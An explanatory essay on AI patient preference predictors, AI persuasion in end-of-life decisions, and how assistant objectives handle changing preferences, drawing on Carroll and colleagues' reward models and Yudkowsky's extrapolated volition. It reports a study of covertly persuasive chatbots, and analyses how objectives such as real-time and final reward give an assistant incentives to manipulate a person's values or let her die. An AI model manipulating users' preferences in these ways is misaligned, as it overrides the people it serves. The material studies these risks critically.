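In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor (P4) is the wrong tool even if people's views stay the same. If a patient's messages reveal what she would want, her family can read them directly and also see when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning a model on the messages discards much of this context. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns it learned from other people's writing. That answer may sound like her, but it relies on the population statistics that P4 was supposed to improve on. The family could not tell which kind of answer they had, because there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages.

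Marchegiani's hardest case is a woman who has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She has often repeated this view in messages and posts. Recently she has told a close friend that she is having doubts, but she still gives her family the old view because she fears their judgment. Then a car crash leaves her unconscious. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever was most common in its training data. If 200 messages express the old view and five express the doubts, it will probably predict that she wants life support. Developers could give recent messages more weight, but those messages would still contain both views, because she was writing to her family and her friend during the same weeks.

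As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever. It would turn the doctor's question into a statement, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage", and its opposite. It would then search the patient's messages for passages close in meaning to each statement and show them word for word, with dates and sources. Her family would see both the old belief and the recent doubts, and would have to decide how to weigh them. The search might also reveal secrets, such as an affair, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the passages first.

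The dilemma leaves out an important middle case, in which a patient's messages contain many weak hints but no clear statement. Suppose ten separate remarks about independence, hospitals and old age are each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. No single remark would persuade a careful relative, but together they would favour refusal by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, if they were independent of one another. Real remarks overlap, so the true figure would be much lower, but a good predictor could still combine them better than a tired family reading a list of them. Marchegiani accepts that a predictor might be more accurate than a retriever, though she thinks it would need a large advantage to make up for being so opaque.

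Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper responds to earlier critics rather than to Marchegiani, but one of its examples bears on her argument. A P4 might support its prediction with an email the patient wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could then judge whether the reason was a good one. But language models sometimes invent plausible details, so someone would have to find the original email. The obvious solution is to use the P4 to weigh the evidence and the retriever to show the family where it came from.

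Some other critics worry that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that humans are also susceptible to framing, and that developers can reduce the problem by combining the answers to several versions of a question. The family should still learn how much those answers differed. If the model's answer is yes for six wordings and no for four, reporting only "yes" would hide how uncertain the prediction is.

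Other critics want certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reasonably answer that no surrogate can offer this either, and that some patients have no surrogate. Another of their papers, *Let's Build It and Find Out!* (2025), responds to doubts about whether a P4 would be accurate enough by proposing to build one and find out.

### Why predictions are hard to check

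Building a predictor may be easier than checking whether its predictions are right. Earp and colleagues give four reasons. There may be no record of what the patient wanted before she lost the ability to decide, nobody can ask her now, and nobody can ask her later if she dies without treatment. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. For example, a patient who wakes after a month on a ventilator may say she is glad to be alive, but she might still have refused treatment if the doctors could have asked her on the day she collapsed.

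Checking predictions only with survivors also hides the worst mistakes. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who is developing models with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Such a model might wrongly predict that 20 patients would refuse treatment and that another 20 would accept it. If doctors followed the model, the first 20 would die and never appear in the results, while some of the second 20 would survive and could report the error. The only visible errors would be unwanted treatment, so developers might adjust the model to predict refusal more often, which would make the hidden errors more common. Ahmad eventually aims for an accuracy of about two-thirds, roughly what surrogates already achieve.

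The best available test is the one researchers have long used for surrogates. They give imaginary scenarios to people who can still decide and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues would also like to study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. A system could make its prediction from older data, and researchers could compare it with what the patient says at that point and, if she recovers, with what she says afterwards. Asking each question twice would improve this test by showing how often patients give the same answer.

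By October 2025, no hospital was using a preference predictor in practice. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, blame how researchers have conceived of these systems more than the difficulty of making them accurate. In their view, developers have tried to build a more sophisticated advance directive, which gives a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. A single stored answer is a poor guide for someone with a severe brain injury, who may need one decision within minutes and another a week later, when her doctors know much more about her prospects.

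### Training a predictor while the person can still answer

A predictor can also be useful before the emergency, when the person can still correct it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that would ask people about different scenarios to learn how the importance they give to long life, comfort and independence changes with the circumstances.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, another team in Singapore (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them. Most had a close relative or friend with a life-limiting illness, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide. The agent used GPT-4o without fine-tuning and worked from what participants told it. Participants first described their preferences, then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to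 a final illness in which their relatives disagreed.

Participants and the agent agreed on 86.7% of decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone completed all five scenarios. This is much higher than the usual figure for surrogates, but participants had just told the agent what they wanted, whereas a surrogate may have to rely on a conversation from years before. Nine of the 15 participants revised a preference while training the agent. They may have worked out what they wanted by thinking through scenarios they had never considered. But if some of them moved towards the agent's answers, the agreement partly reflects its influence on them. A comparison group who considered the same scenarios without an agent would help separate the two explanations.

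Some commentators on P4 have suggested that it could fill in a draft directive for a person to correct and approve. That would solve the problem of having nobody to ask, but every box on the draft would already be marked, like the forms that swayed some patients in Pennsylvania. An AI helping Ruth should therefore ask for her own answer before showing her its prediction. If the two differ, it should record both, along with any reason she gives for changing or keeping her answer.

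## An AI assistant that can change the preference it serves

Asking for Ruth's own answer first protects it only if she hasn't already discussed the decision with an AI, and many patients will have. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a qualitative study, describes patients who used language models to compare treatments before they saw a doctor and sometimes followed the models' advice.

In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 adults with advanced cancer in the emergency department to receive structured advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. They measured how much each patient's score changed on a scale of preferences about care in advanced cancer. A model counted as no worse than the clinician if the researchers could rule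 out a shortfall of more than 1.7 points. ChatGPT's advice changed scores by 0.35 points more than the clinician's (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.94) and DeepSeek's by 0.10 points less (−0.75 to 0.56), so both met this standard easily.

This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because every patient received advice and the trial can't show how much any of it changed their minds. A model could have matched the clinician even if neither changed anyone's mind. A bigger change also counted as better advice, although a patient who already understood her prospects might rightly keep her original view. Yu and colleagues conclude that patients were more satisfied with the models' advice, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.578). They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in February 2026 and posted it before peer review.

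A pilot study in Hong Kong aims more openly to change minds. In *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) plan to offer a chatbot and nursing consultations to relatives of nursing-home residents. Many relatives are reluctant to plan for the end of life because they believe aggressive treatment helps, and the researchers hope to make them more ready to plan. So far they have published only the protocol.

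Experiments on other subjects give a better idea of how strongly an AI can influence people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on 3,160 chatbot users. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in four experiments that AI is now better at this kind of written argument than skilled human persuaders.

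A chatbot can also shift people's priorities without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The conversations still moved people's priorities towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the fixed text did, though the effect had almost disappeared by the next task. The effects of more directive conversations can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to a chatbot instructed to make their strict moral judgments more lenient and their lenient ones stricter. According to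 Rahman and colleagues, the change lasted two weeks.

None of these experiments concerned the participants' own deaths, and people may hold firmer views about resuscitation than about basic income. But a patient in an emergency department may have to decide within an hour of the conversation. A shift in her preference that fades by the evening does little harm if she is choosing a film, but if she signs a refusal of resuscitation in the meantime, it will still be on file the next morning.

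### A model in which the person's judgments change

Yu and colleagues measured how much preferences changed, but an assistant also needs a standard for which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues compare possible standards using a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system takes a series of actions. Each action moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each move, and the best policy, or plan of action, has the highest expected total score.

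The reward function in that model never changes. A DR-MDP lets it change, and has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, each written θ, which include anything that affects her judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions the assistant can take
- T, the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the action
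- R_θ, a separate reward function for each state of mind

T covers both kinds of state, so an action can change Ruth as well as her circumstances. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so she can judge times when she would think differently. For example, at 45 she can dread the contented dementia that she would enjoy at 82.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, an assistant might know all of Ruth's preferences and exactly how they would change, but still not know what to do.

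Suppose Ruth is content with a normal lifespan and has an assistant that acts once a year for three years. Each year it can promote life extension, which makes or keeps her keen on it, or do nothing, in which case she becomes or stays content. She scores its actions as follows.

| | While content | While keen |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promotes life extension | −4 | +3 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0 | −1 |

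Ruth wants no promotion in any year while she is content, even in years when she would be keen, but while she is keen she wants it every year, including the year when she was still content. These preferences conflict, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

### Eight ways to add up the scores

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score Ruth would give year t in state of mind θ. Her state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ in year t and θ₃ after the third year. Σ is the sum over the three years.

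| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Promote every year | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), each year judged as she feels that year | 2 | 0 |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ₃, t), every year judged as she feels at the end | 9 | 0 |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t), every year judged as she felt at the start | −12 | 0 |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ P(θ, t) × r(θ, t), where P(θ, t) is the chance that she would be in state of mind θ in year t without the assistant, and the second Σ adds up the states of mind | −12 | 0 |
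| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), but only with policies that let her state of mind develop as it would without the assistant | Not allowed | 0 |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current year only | −4 | 0 |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), every year judged from one chosen state of mind θ* | −12 or 9 | 0 or −3 |
| ParetoUD | Σ r(θ, t) must be at least as high as with inaction for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and no worse for the rest | Not allowed | Allowed |

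Real-time reward favours promotion because one bad year leads to two good ones (−4 + 3 + 3 = 2). Final reward favours it more strongly because Ruth is keen by the end and gives all three years +3, including the first, which she disliked at the time. By her initial standards, each year scores −4. Natural shifts reward gives the same scores, because she would have stayed content without the assistant.

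With a one-year horizon, the assistant compares −4 for promoting with 0 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. If Ruth had already been keen when it met her, it would have compared 3 with −1 and kept promoting. Privileged reward depends on whose judgment developers choose. One candidate is extrapolated volition, which is what Ruth would want if she knew more and thought longer. ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) requires that Ruth lose nothing by the standards of any state of mind she could reach. She loses 4 points from even one year of promotion by the standards she has while content, so doing nothing is the only option it allows.

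According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimising real-time reward, and RLHF comes close to optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Both objectives favour promotion here.

### Education and manipulation can have the same scores

Real-time reward looks worse over a longer period. The total for H years of promotion is −4 + 3(H − 1), or 3H − 7. Promotion scores lower than the alternative over two years but higher over three, and its total reaches 293 over a hundred. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The longer the assistant expects Ruth to live, the more reason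 it therefore has to override her first objections.

The assistant may even do something a person opposes whether or not it has influenced her. In another of their examples, a person originally gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Once the assistant has influenced her, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction both times, but the assistant keeps influencing her because its influence raises both scores. An assistant that lowered a patient's standards until everything pleased her would likewise get high scores.

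Initial reward removes that incentive, but it can hold people to views they would have outgrown. If Ruth was keen on life extension when the assistant started, it would keep promoting life extension, which would keep her keen. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. By his initial standards, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, someone who longs at 45 to reach 120 could commit themselves to ten more years of treatment at 110, even if they are weary by then.

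The scores alone don't show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to two stories. In one, a recommender system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad to see more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise, and once she has, she is glad of the nudges. Most people would object to the first and many would accept the second, so no formula that uses only the scores can match both judgments.

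Promoting life extension to Ruth could be like either story. The assistant might advertise an unproven supplement every morning until she wants it, or it might explain that a treatment would add healthy years when she had assumed they would be frail ones. As in the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, her answers alone aren't enough to tell why she changed her mind. Someone has to look at how it happened, including whether the claims were true, whether she heard the other side, and whether she could have told the assistant to stop.

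ParetoUD avoids this judgment by allowing only influence that the person would welcome in every state of mind. Sometimes the assistant can still do a lot under this rule. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The two possible future Taylors disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either. For the same reason, it could remind Ruth to have her blood pressure checked if she would welcome the reminder whether she hoped to reach 90 or 150.

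### What death does to the sums

Ruth lives for three years in each of these calculations, whatever the assistant does. If its actions affect how long she lives, the totals cover different numbers of years, and the position of zero on the scale starts to matter.

After Ruth dies, she has no state of mind and gives no scores. The simplest approach is to add nothing for those years, which counts a year of being dead the same as a year scored 0. A longer life then raises the total if her scores are positive and lowers it if they are negative. In the example, a contented year without promotion also scores 0, so the assistant would rate leaving her content for three years the same as letting her die after one.

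That is plainly wrong if Ruth enjoys her life, so her scores need to include some value for being alive. The next table adds the same number for every year she lives.

| Added to each year alive | Promote for three years | Do nothing for three years | Do nothing, and she dies after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 17 | 15 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −13 | −15 | −5 |

Promotion scores 2 points higher than doing nothing in every row, so Ruth's reactions to the assistant over a fixed three years would be the same in all of them. But across the rows, an early death goes from the worst of the three outcomes to the best.

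Developers can't tell from ordinary training data which row is right. The usual model of human choice uses only the difference in value between two options, so adding 5 points to every year doesn't change its predictions about choices between lives of equal length. To find the zero point, developers would have to ask Ruth to compare living with dying, as interviewers do in the time trade-off. Her answer might also change with her health, since some people are happy in conditions that the public rates as worse than death.

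If her scores are negative, the assistant can raise the total real-time reward by relieving her pain, persuading her to mind it less, or shortening the time she spends in pain. Only the effect on the total counts, so the assistant will use whichever method is easiest or most reliable. A doctor would keep trying to relieve the pain for as long as there was any hope of success.

Final reward has a different problem, because a dead person can't look back on her life. The nearest substitute is her last state of mind before death, which makes the assistant's reward depend on when she dies. Suppose Ruth has spent 1,000 days with the assistant and would rate each of them +1 today. She could live another 100 days, but there is a 10% chance that she would end them depressed and rate every day −1, including the first thousand. The expected total is 0.9 × 1,100 − 0.1 × 1,100 = 880 if she lives on and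 1,000 if she dies today, so the assistant would do better to let her die while she is cheerful.

A proposal in *Constructive Alignment* runs into the same difficulty. The paper criticises ParetoUD as so cautious that it would often recommend inaction, and argues that because AI systems will inevitably influence people, developers should limit that influence. One limit requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged from her final state of mind, to stay below a set level. An assistant that talks someone into dying meets this requirement if she dies convinced, even though she might have changed her mind a week later. Another limit, on conflict between short-term wants and lasting values, would offer some protection if the wish to die went against everything else she cared about.

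### When doing nothing lets the person die

The natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD objectives all compare the assistant's policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues use inaction to represent how the person would have developed on her own, but a person with an untreated fatal illness would die rather than develop further.

Suppose Ruth has pneumonia and will die by tomorrow unless the assistant arranges treatment. She scores the first day of treatment at −2 and each of the two good days it leads to at +3. She scores both the first day without treatment and being dead at 0. She would give the same scores whether she was ill or recovered.

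| Objective | Treat | Do nothing | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, final or initial reward | 4 | 0 | Treats her |
| Natural shifts reward | −2 | 0 | Lets her die |
| Constrained real-time reward | Not allowed | 0 | Lets her die |
| Myopic reward | −2 | 0 | Lets her die |
| Privileged reward, using Ruth's own judgment | 4 | 0 | Treats her |
| ParetoUD | 4 for every θ | 0 for every θ | Treats her |

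Ruth wants treatment in every state of mind, but three of the eight objectives let her die. Natural shifts reward weights each day by the states of mind she would have had without the assistant. She would have had none after the first day, so her two good days get no weight. Constrained real-time reward requires her states of mind to develop as they would have without the assistant. Treatment breaks that requirement because she wakes up on the second day. Myopic reward counts only the first day, which is unpleasant.

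One possible repair is to define inaction as the status quo in which the system doesn't exist, which is how Carroll and colleagues describe the baseline for ParetoUD. In a hospital without AI, doctors would treat the pneumonia, so the baseline would include treatment. But if Ruth is alone at home and only the assistant notices that she can't breathe, the baseline is her death. And once hospitals have relied on AI for ten years to detect pneumonia, nobody will know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues accept this difficulty in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

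ParetoUD saves Ruth only because she would favor treatment in all her possible states of mind. Suppose there is also a small chance that she survives with brain damage and such despair that she would give every day alive −1. By that standard, three days of life score −3 and dying after the first scores −1, so the assistant may not treat her. This holds whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, because ParetoUD forbids any action that scores worse than doing nothing in even one state of mind she could reach. If she is already on a ventilator, doing nothing keeps her alive, and the assistant may not switch the machine off if there is a single possible state of mind in which she would want to continue. Whether she is kept alive would therefore depend on whether someone had already connected her, even if her prospects were the same.

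Initial reward handles death better, because Ruth can say beforehand how bad she thinks it would be. But it ignores what the patient has come to enjoy since, the same weakness Dresser saw in Dworkin's defence of directives. Real-time reward counts her present enjoyment, but it leaves the assistant free to change what she enjoys and needs a zero point that is hard to measure. Privileged reward works if developers have chosen the right judge, but they have no agreed way to choose one.

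However, an assistant could use different objectives for different decisions. It could follow Ruth's current wishes when deciding whether to arrange treatment, and her earlier wishes when deciding whether to try to change her mind. In the examples, it would then arrange treatment for her pneumonia and leave her content with a normal lifespan. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, suggests a stricter test for influence, that the person should approve of it both before and after. Someone persuaded to refuse treatment may not live to give the second approval, so an assistant should be much more careful about persuading people to refuse.

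This division is difficult to maintain because informing Ruth can also influence her. She may say, "Tell me about new treatments, but don't try to sell them to me," but even a neutral conversation may shift her priorities for an hour. Openness helps to some extent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to. If Ruth's assistant has argued for or against a treatment, it should tell her so and record that fact with her answer. Before anyone acts on a refusal that would end her life, a person who took no part in the argument should ask her again, preferably the next day.

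## The proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more

Developers who want an assistant to judge everything from one state of mind could choose the state Ruth would be in if she knew the relevant facts, had thought for longer and could reason better than anyone can now. What she would want in that state is her extrapolated preference. If an AI could work out that preference, her changes of mind might matter much less, because her answers at 45, 70 and 82 might all be imperfect attempts at the same answer.

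### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this idea in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He describes a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition.

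He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where the results agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Yudkowsky uses three terms for the difficulties it would face:

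- Spread is unpredictability. If further thought could lead Ruth to settle on either 90 or 120, her volition is spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Ruth's volition is muddled if she would resent a life-extending treatment when she had it and demand it when she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

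Yudkowsky wants increases in these three to make the AI reluctant to act on positive instructions well before it stops acting on warnings. While still writing the essay, he came to doubt that this rule belonged in the AI's starting design. The rule is also hard to apply to death, because an extrapolated Ruth would be giving a warning whether she objected to dying or to being kept alive.

If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. That is a sensible precaution before reorganising a civilisation, but a patient with pneumonia may die during the delay.

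Yudkowsky designed the proposal for an AI that would combine everyone's volition, not for individual patients. The AI's first task would be to find out what procedure people wanted to replace it with. He rejects starting from each person separately, partly because people with Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would call rescue if the AI extrapolated their volition alone.

This is the difficulty with Ruth at 82. An AI that extrapolated from her mind at that age might find little more than a wish for lunch and the garden, while one that started from her mind at 71 would find her refusal of antibiotics. Extrapolation therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, because somebody still has to decide which age to start from.

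Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for people helping a friend. He says they should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too tempted to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a care home's AI that has to guess Ruth's wishes from her records is in much the same position as a human helper.

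### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had worked on similar ideas for over a century. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, traces them from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to Peter Railton in 1986. Railton defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning.

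The words "want himself to want" matter because a fully informed Ruth would already know the result of a blood test and so would not want one for herself, but she would advise the actual Ruth to have one. Philosophers therefore call such theories ideal-adviser theories.

An ideal-adviser theory is a claim about what a person's good is, so one clear counterexample can refute it. Extrapolated volition is a method of estimating what people value, so it could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. The number of errors we can tolerate depends on the decision, and it is very small when a patient may die.

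### Extrapolating Ruth in four stages

Suppose an AI begins with Ruth's wish, at 45, to live to 90, and first corrects her beliefs about healthy ageing. As before, she wants to live until her chance of good health falls below 50%. She thinks this chance will be 50% at 90 and will fall by two percentage points a year. If the true chance is ten points higher at every age, her answer becomes 95, and if it is ten points lower, her answer becomes 85. Like Fred when he learns where the diamond is, she changes her answer but still wants the same thing.

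Next, the AI estimates what she would conclude after long deliberation. She might decide that an unhealthy year is only half as bad as a healthy year is good. Extra years would then be worth having until her chance of good health fell to one third, at about age 98 on her original estimate and 103 on the more favourable one. She may not expect this conclusion, but she could follow every step towards it.

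The third stage lets her sample old age, perhaps through a simulation. The dialysis study suggests she might find frailty more bearable than she expects. But after a month she would still be judging it by the standards of a 45-year-old, whereas a real 90-year-old would have had decades to adjust. If the simulation also gave her those decades, it could change what she cared about as well as what she knew.

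In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give it to him now. He would rather use his present values to judge the experiences he might have, including satisfying new desires. Ruth's AI could likewise tell her that she would probably enjoy life at 95 without treating that enjoyment as her present consent.

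Finally, the AI enlarges her memory and intelligence. This could give her new reasons to go on living, as explained in the discussion of endless life. She might want to live for 4,000 years to follow pursuits that the original Ruth could not understand even in outline.

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* argues that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. This is a useful test of whether such an answer is still Ruth's. Her reason for wanting a certain number of years therefore matters more than the number. The original Ruth could recognise a wish for 400 years if the enlarged Ruth wanted the time so that she could know her great-great-grandchildren, but not a wish for 95 years that rested on something she would never understand.

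By this test, her answer will usually stop being recognisably hers in the fourth stage, when she can no longer follow the reasons for it. This could also happen while she samples old age, if the experience replaces her concerns instead of informing them. Correcting her facts and letting her deliberate are much safer, because she could check the result herself.

### Whether the order matters

Correcting Ruth's facts and letting her deliberate gave an answer of 103. The order of these two steps doesn't affect that calculation, because new facts change her chance of good health and deliberation changes how much she minds poor health. The order matters when one step affects how she responds to the next.

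For example, if Ruth deliberates before she learns the facts, she may persuade herself that 90 is the right age to die and become attached to that view. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Good news about healthy ageing might then change her answer less than if she had heard it first.

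The result could also depend on whether Ruth samples old age before or after the enlargement. She might adjust to being forgetful if she started with her ordinary mind, but find it unbearable if she started with a perfect memory, because she would have so much more to lose.

Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer, and to give up if neither did. That doesn't help if one order clearly gives 90 and the other clearly gives 103, because the AI would stop at the first answer it reached. It would do better to try several orders and tell Ruth the range. If every order gave more than 90, she would have good reason to reconsider. If the orders disagreed widely, the AI would have found spread, and no single figure should be called her real preference.

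### Comparing lives that nobody can live together

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisers, which crazy88 and the co-author apply to extrapolated volition. One is that an improved Ruth's views would change over time, so there would be many advisers, and they might disagree with each other.

Two other objections concern how an adviser could compare whole lives. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. Ruth cannot both die at 90 among her friends and outlive them all by sixty years. Sobel considers an adviser who lives every life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a changed point of view may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane.

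The post suggests a parliament, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth who had developed in different ways, and let them vote and trade with each other. No version would have to live all the lives, but none would have enough experience to compare them all, and the result would depend on which versions were included.

That choice could decide a vote about lifespan. Suppose one simulated Ruth lives to 85 and another to 150, and the AI picks members at random from all the years they live after 45. The longer-lived Ruth would supply 105 of the 145 years, and so about 72% of the seats, and might win for that reason alone. Giving each life one seat would remove this advantage, but somebody would still have to choose which lives to simulate.

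Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to a near-perfect existence might think the ordinary Ruth better off dead. The adviser might see Ruth's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. An AI that based treatment decisions on such advice would be very dangerous.

Yudkowsky replies that this judgement may come from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. A consistent adviser would know how Ruth felt and would judge Ruth's life by what it contained, not by how far it fell below the adviser's own. That removes one source of bias, but the adviser could still have standards that Ruth's life failed to meet. Another commenter argues that such an adviser should recommend raising Ruth to the adviser's level instead of letting her die. That is better advice if anyone can follow it, but no care home can raise Ruth to that level.

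### When the adviser cares about different things

Connie Rosati, another critic of ideal advisers, argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about (see Norlin's 1995 review of her work). Full information might change Ruth so much that she would lose interest in her family and advise her original self to spend less time with them. Ruth could reasonably ask why knowing more gives the adviser any authority over that choice.

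Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motives include her ideals, so the adviser can take account of the kind of person she hopes to become. Yudkowsky's proposal does this too, since it is based on what we would want if we were more like the people we wished to be. If Ruth wishes she were less afraid of depending on others, an AI could estimate what she would choose without that fear. This works well as long as her ideals agree, but if she wants both to accept death calmly and never to give up, appealing to her ideals may only replace one conflict with another.

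Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, and argues that her five arguments fail to establish it. If he is right, a much longer life might be good for Ruth even if she could never care about having one. But an AI that gave her such a life for that reason would be acting on a theory of what is good for her rather than on her preference.

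### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we cannot make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. Her most famous example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but nobody can know what it is like beforehand, and becoming a vampire changes what a person wants. Paul thinks choosing to have a child is similar. She suggests deciding such questions by asking whether we want to discover what the new life is like.

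Extreme old age could be transformative in the same way. Ruth can't know at 45 how it feels to be 110, and getting there might change what she cares about. If she chooses by asking whether she wants to find out what it's like, the method favours living on, since she can't discover anything once she is dead. Someone who doesn't want to find out can still reasonably refuse a longer life.

One reply is that Ruth needn't imagine dialysis accurately if she knows how hundreds of similar patients feel about it. Richard Pettigrew has defended this kind of answer, in which a person treats her future values as uncertain and estimates them from evidence. Paul objects that relying on such evidence can leave people alienated from their own choices, because they let strangers' reactions decide who they will become. For much longer lives, the evidence doesn't exist, because there are no 150-year-olds to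 ask. An AI might predict more accurately than any survey whether Ruth would be glad afterwards, but like the vampires' testimony, its prediction wouldn't tell her whether to become the person who would be glad.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) deals with this by taking a weighted average of the values of the person's past, present and future selves. The best choice is the one that scores highest on that average. Future selves who have more in common with the present one may deserve more weight, and past selves may deserve some weight because of sacrifices they made.

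Here is how this might work if Ruth, at 45, had to choose now whether to accept a treatment that would let her live past 90. She would reach 100 only with the treatment. The scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Weight | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 30 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ruth at 45 | 0.6 | 4 | 7 |
| Ruth at 100 | 0.3 | 9 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Treatment narrowly wins, although Ruth is against it at both 30 and 45. But if she refuses it, her 100-year-old self will never exist to regret refusing. If we count only the selves who would exist under each option, the average for refusing rises to 4.8/0.7, or about 6.9, and refusing wins easily. An AI using this method would therefore need a rule about selves who may never exist.

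It would also need weights and a common scale for the scores. A 9 from Ruth at 100 may not mean the same as a 9 from Ruth at 45, just as two patients can use a pain scale differently. Letting Ruth set the weights would respect her authority, but it would give her present self control over how much her other selves count. Pettigrew's method is still useful for showing what a disagreement depends on. If treatment looks worthwhile only if the 100-year-old's weight is at least 0.3, Ruth can ask herself whether she cares that much about the person she might be at 100.

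### Assistants that don't look for a true preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what it means for AI to be aligned with a person's preferences when those preferences change or conflict. Instead, they propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and a more specialized system with standards suited to its job. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

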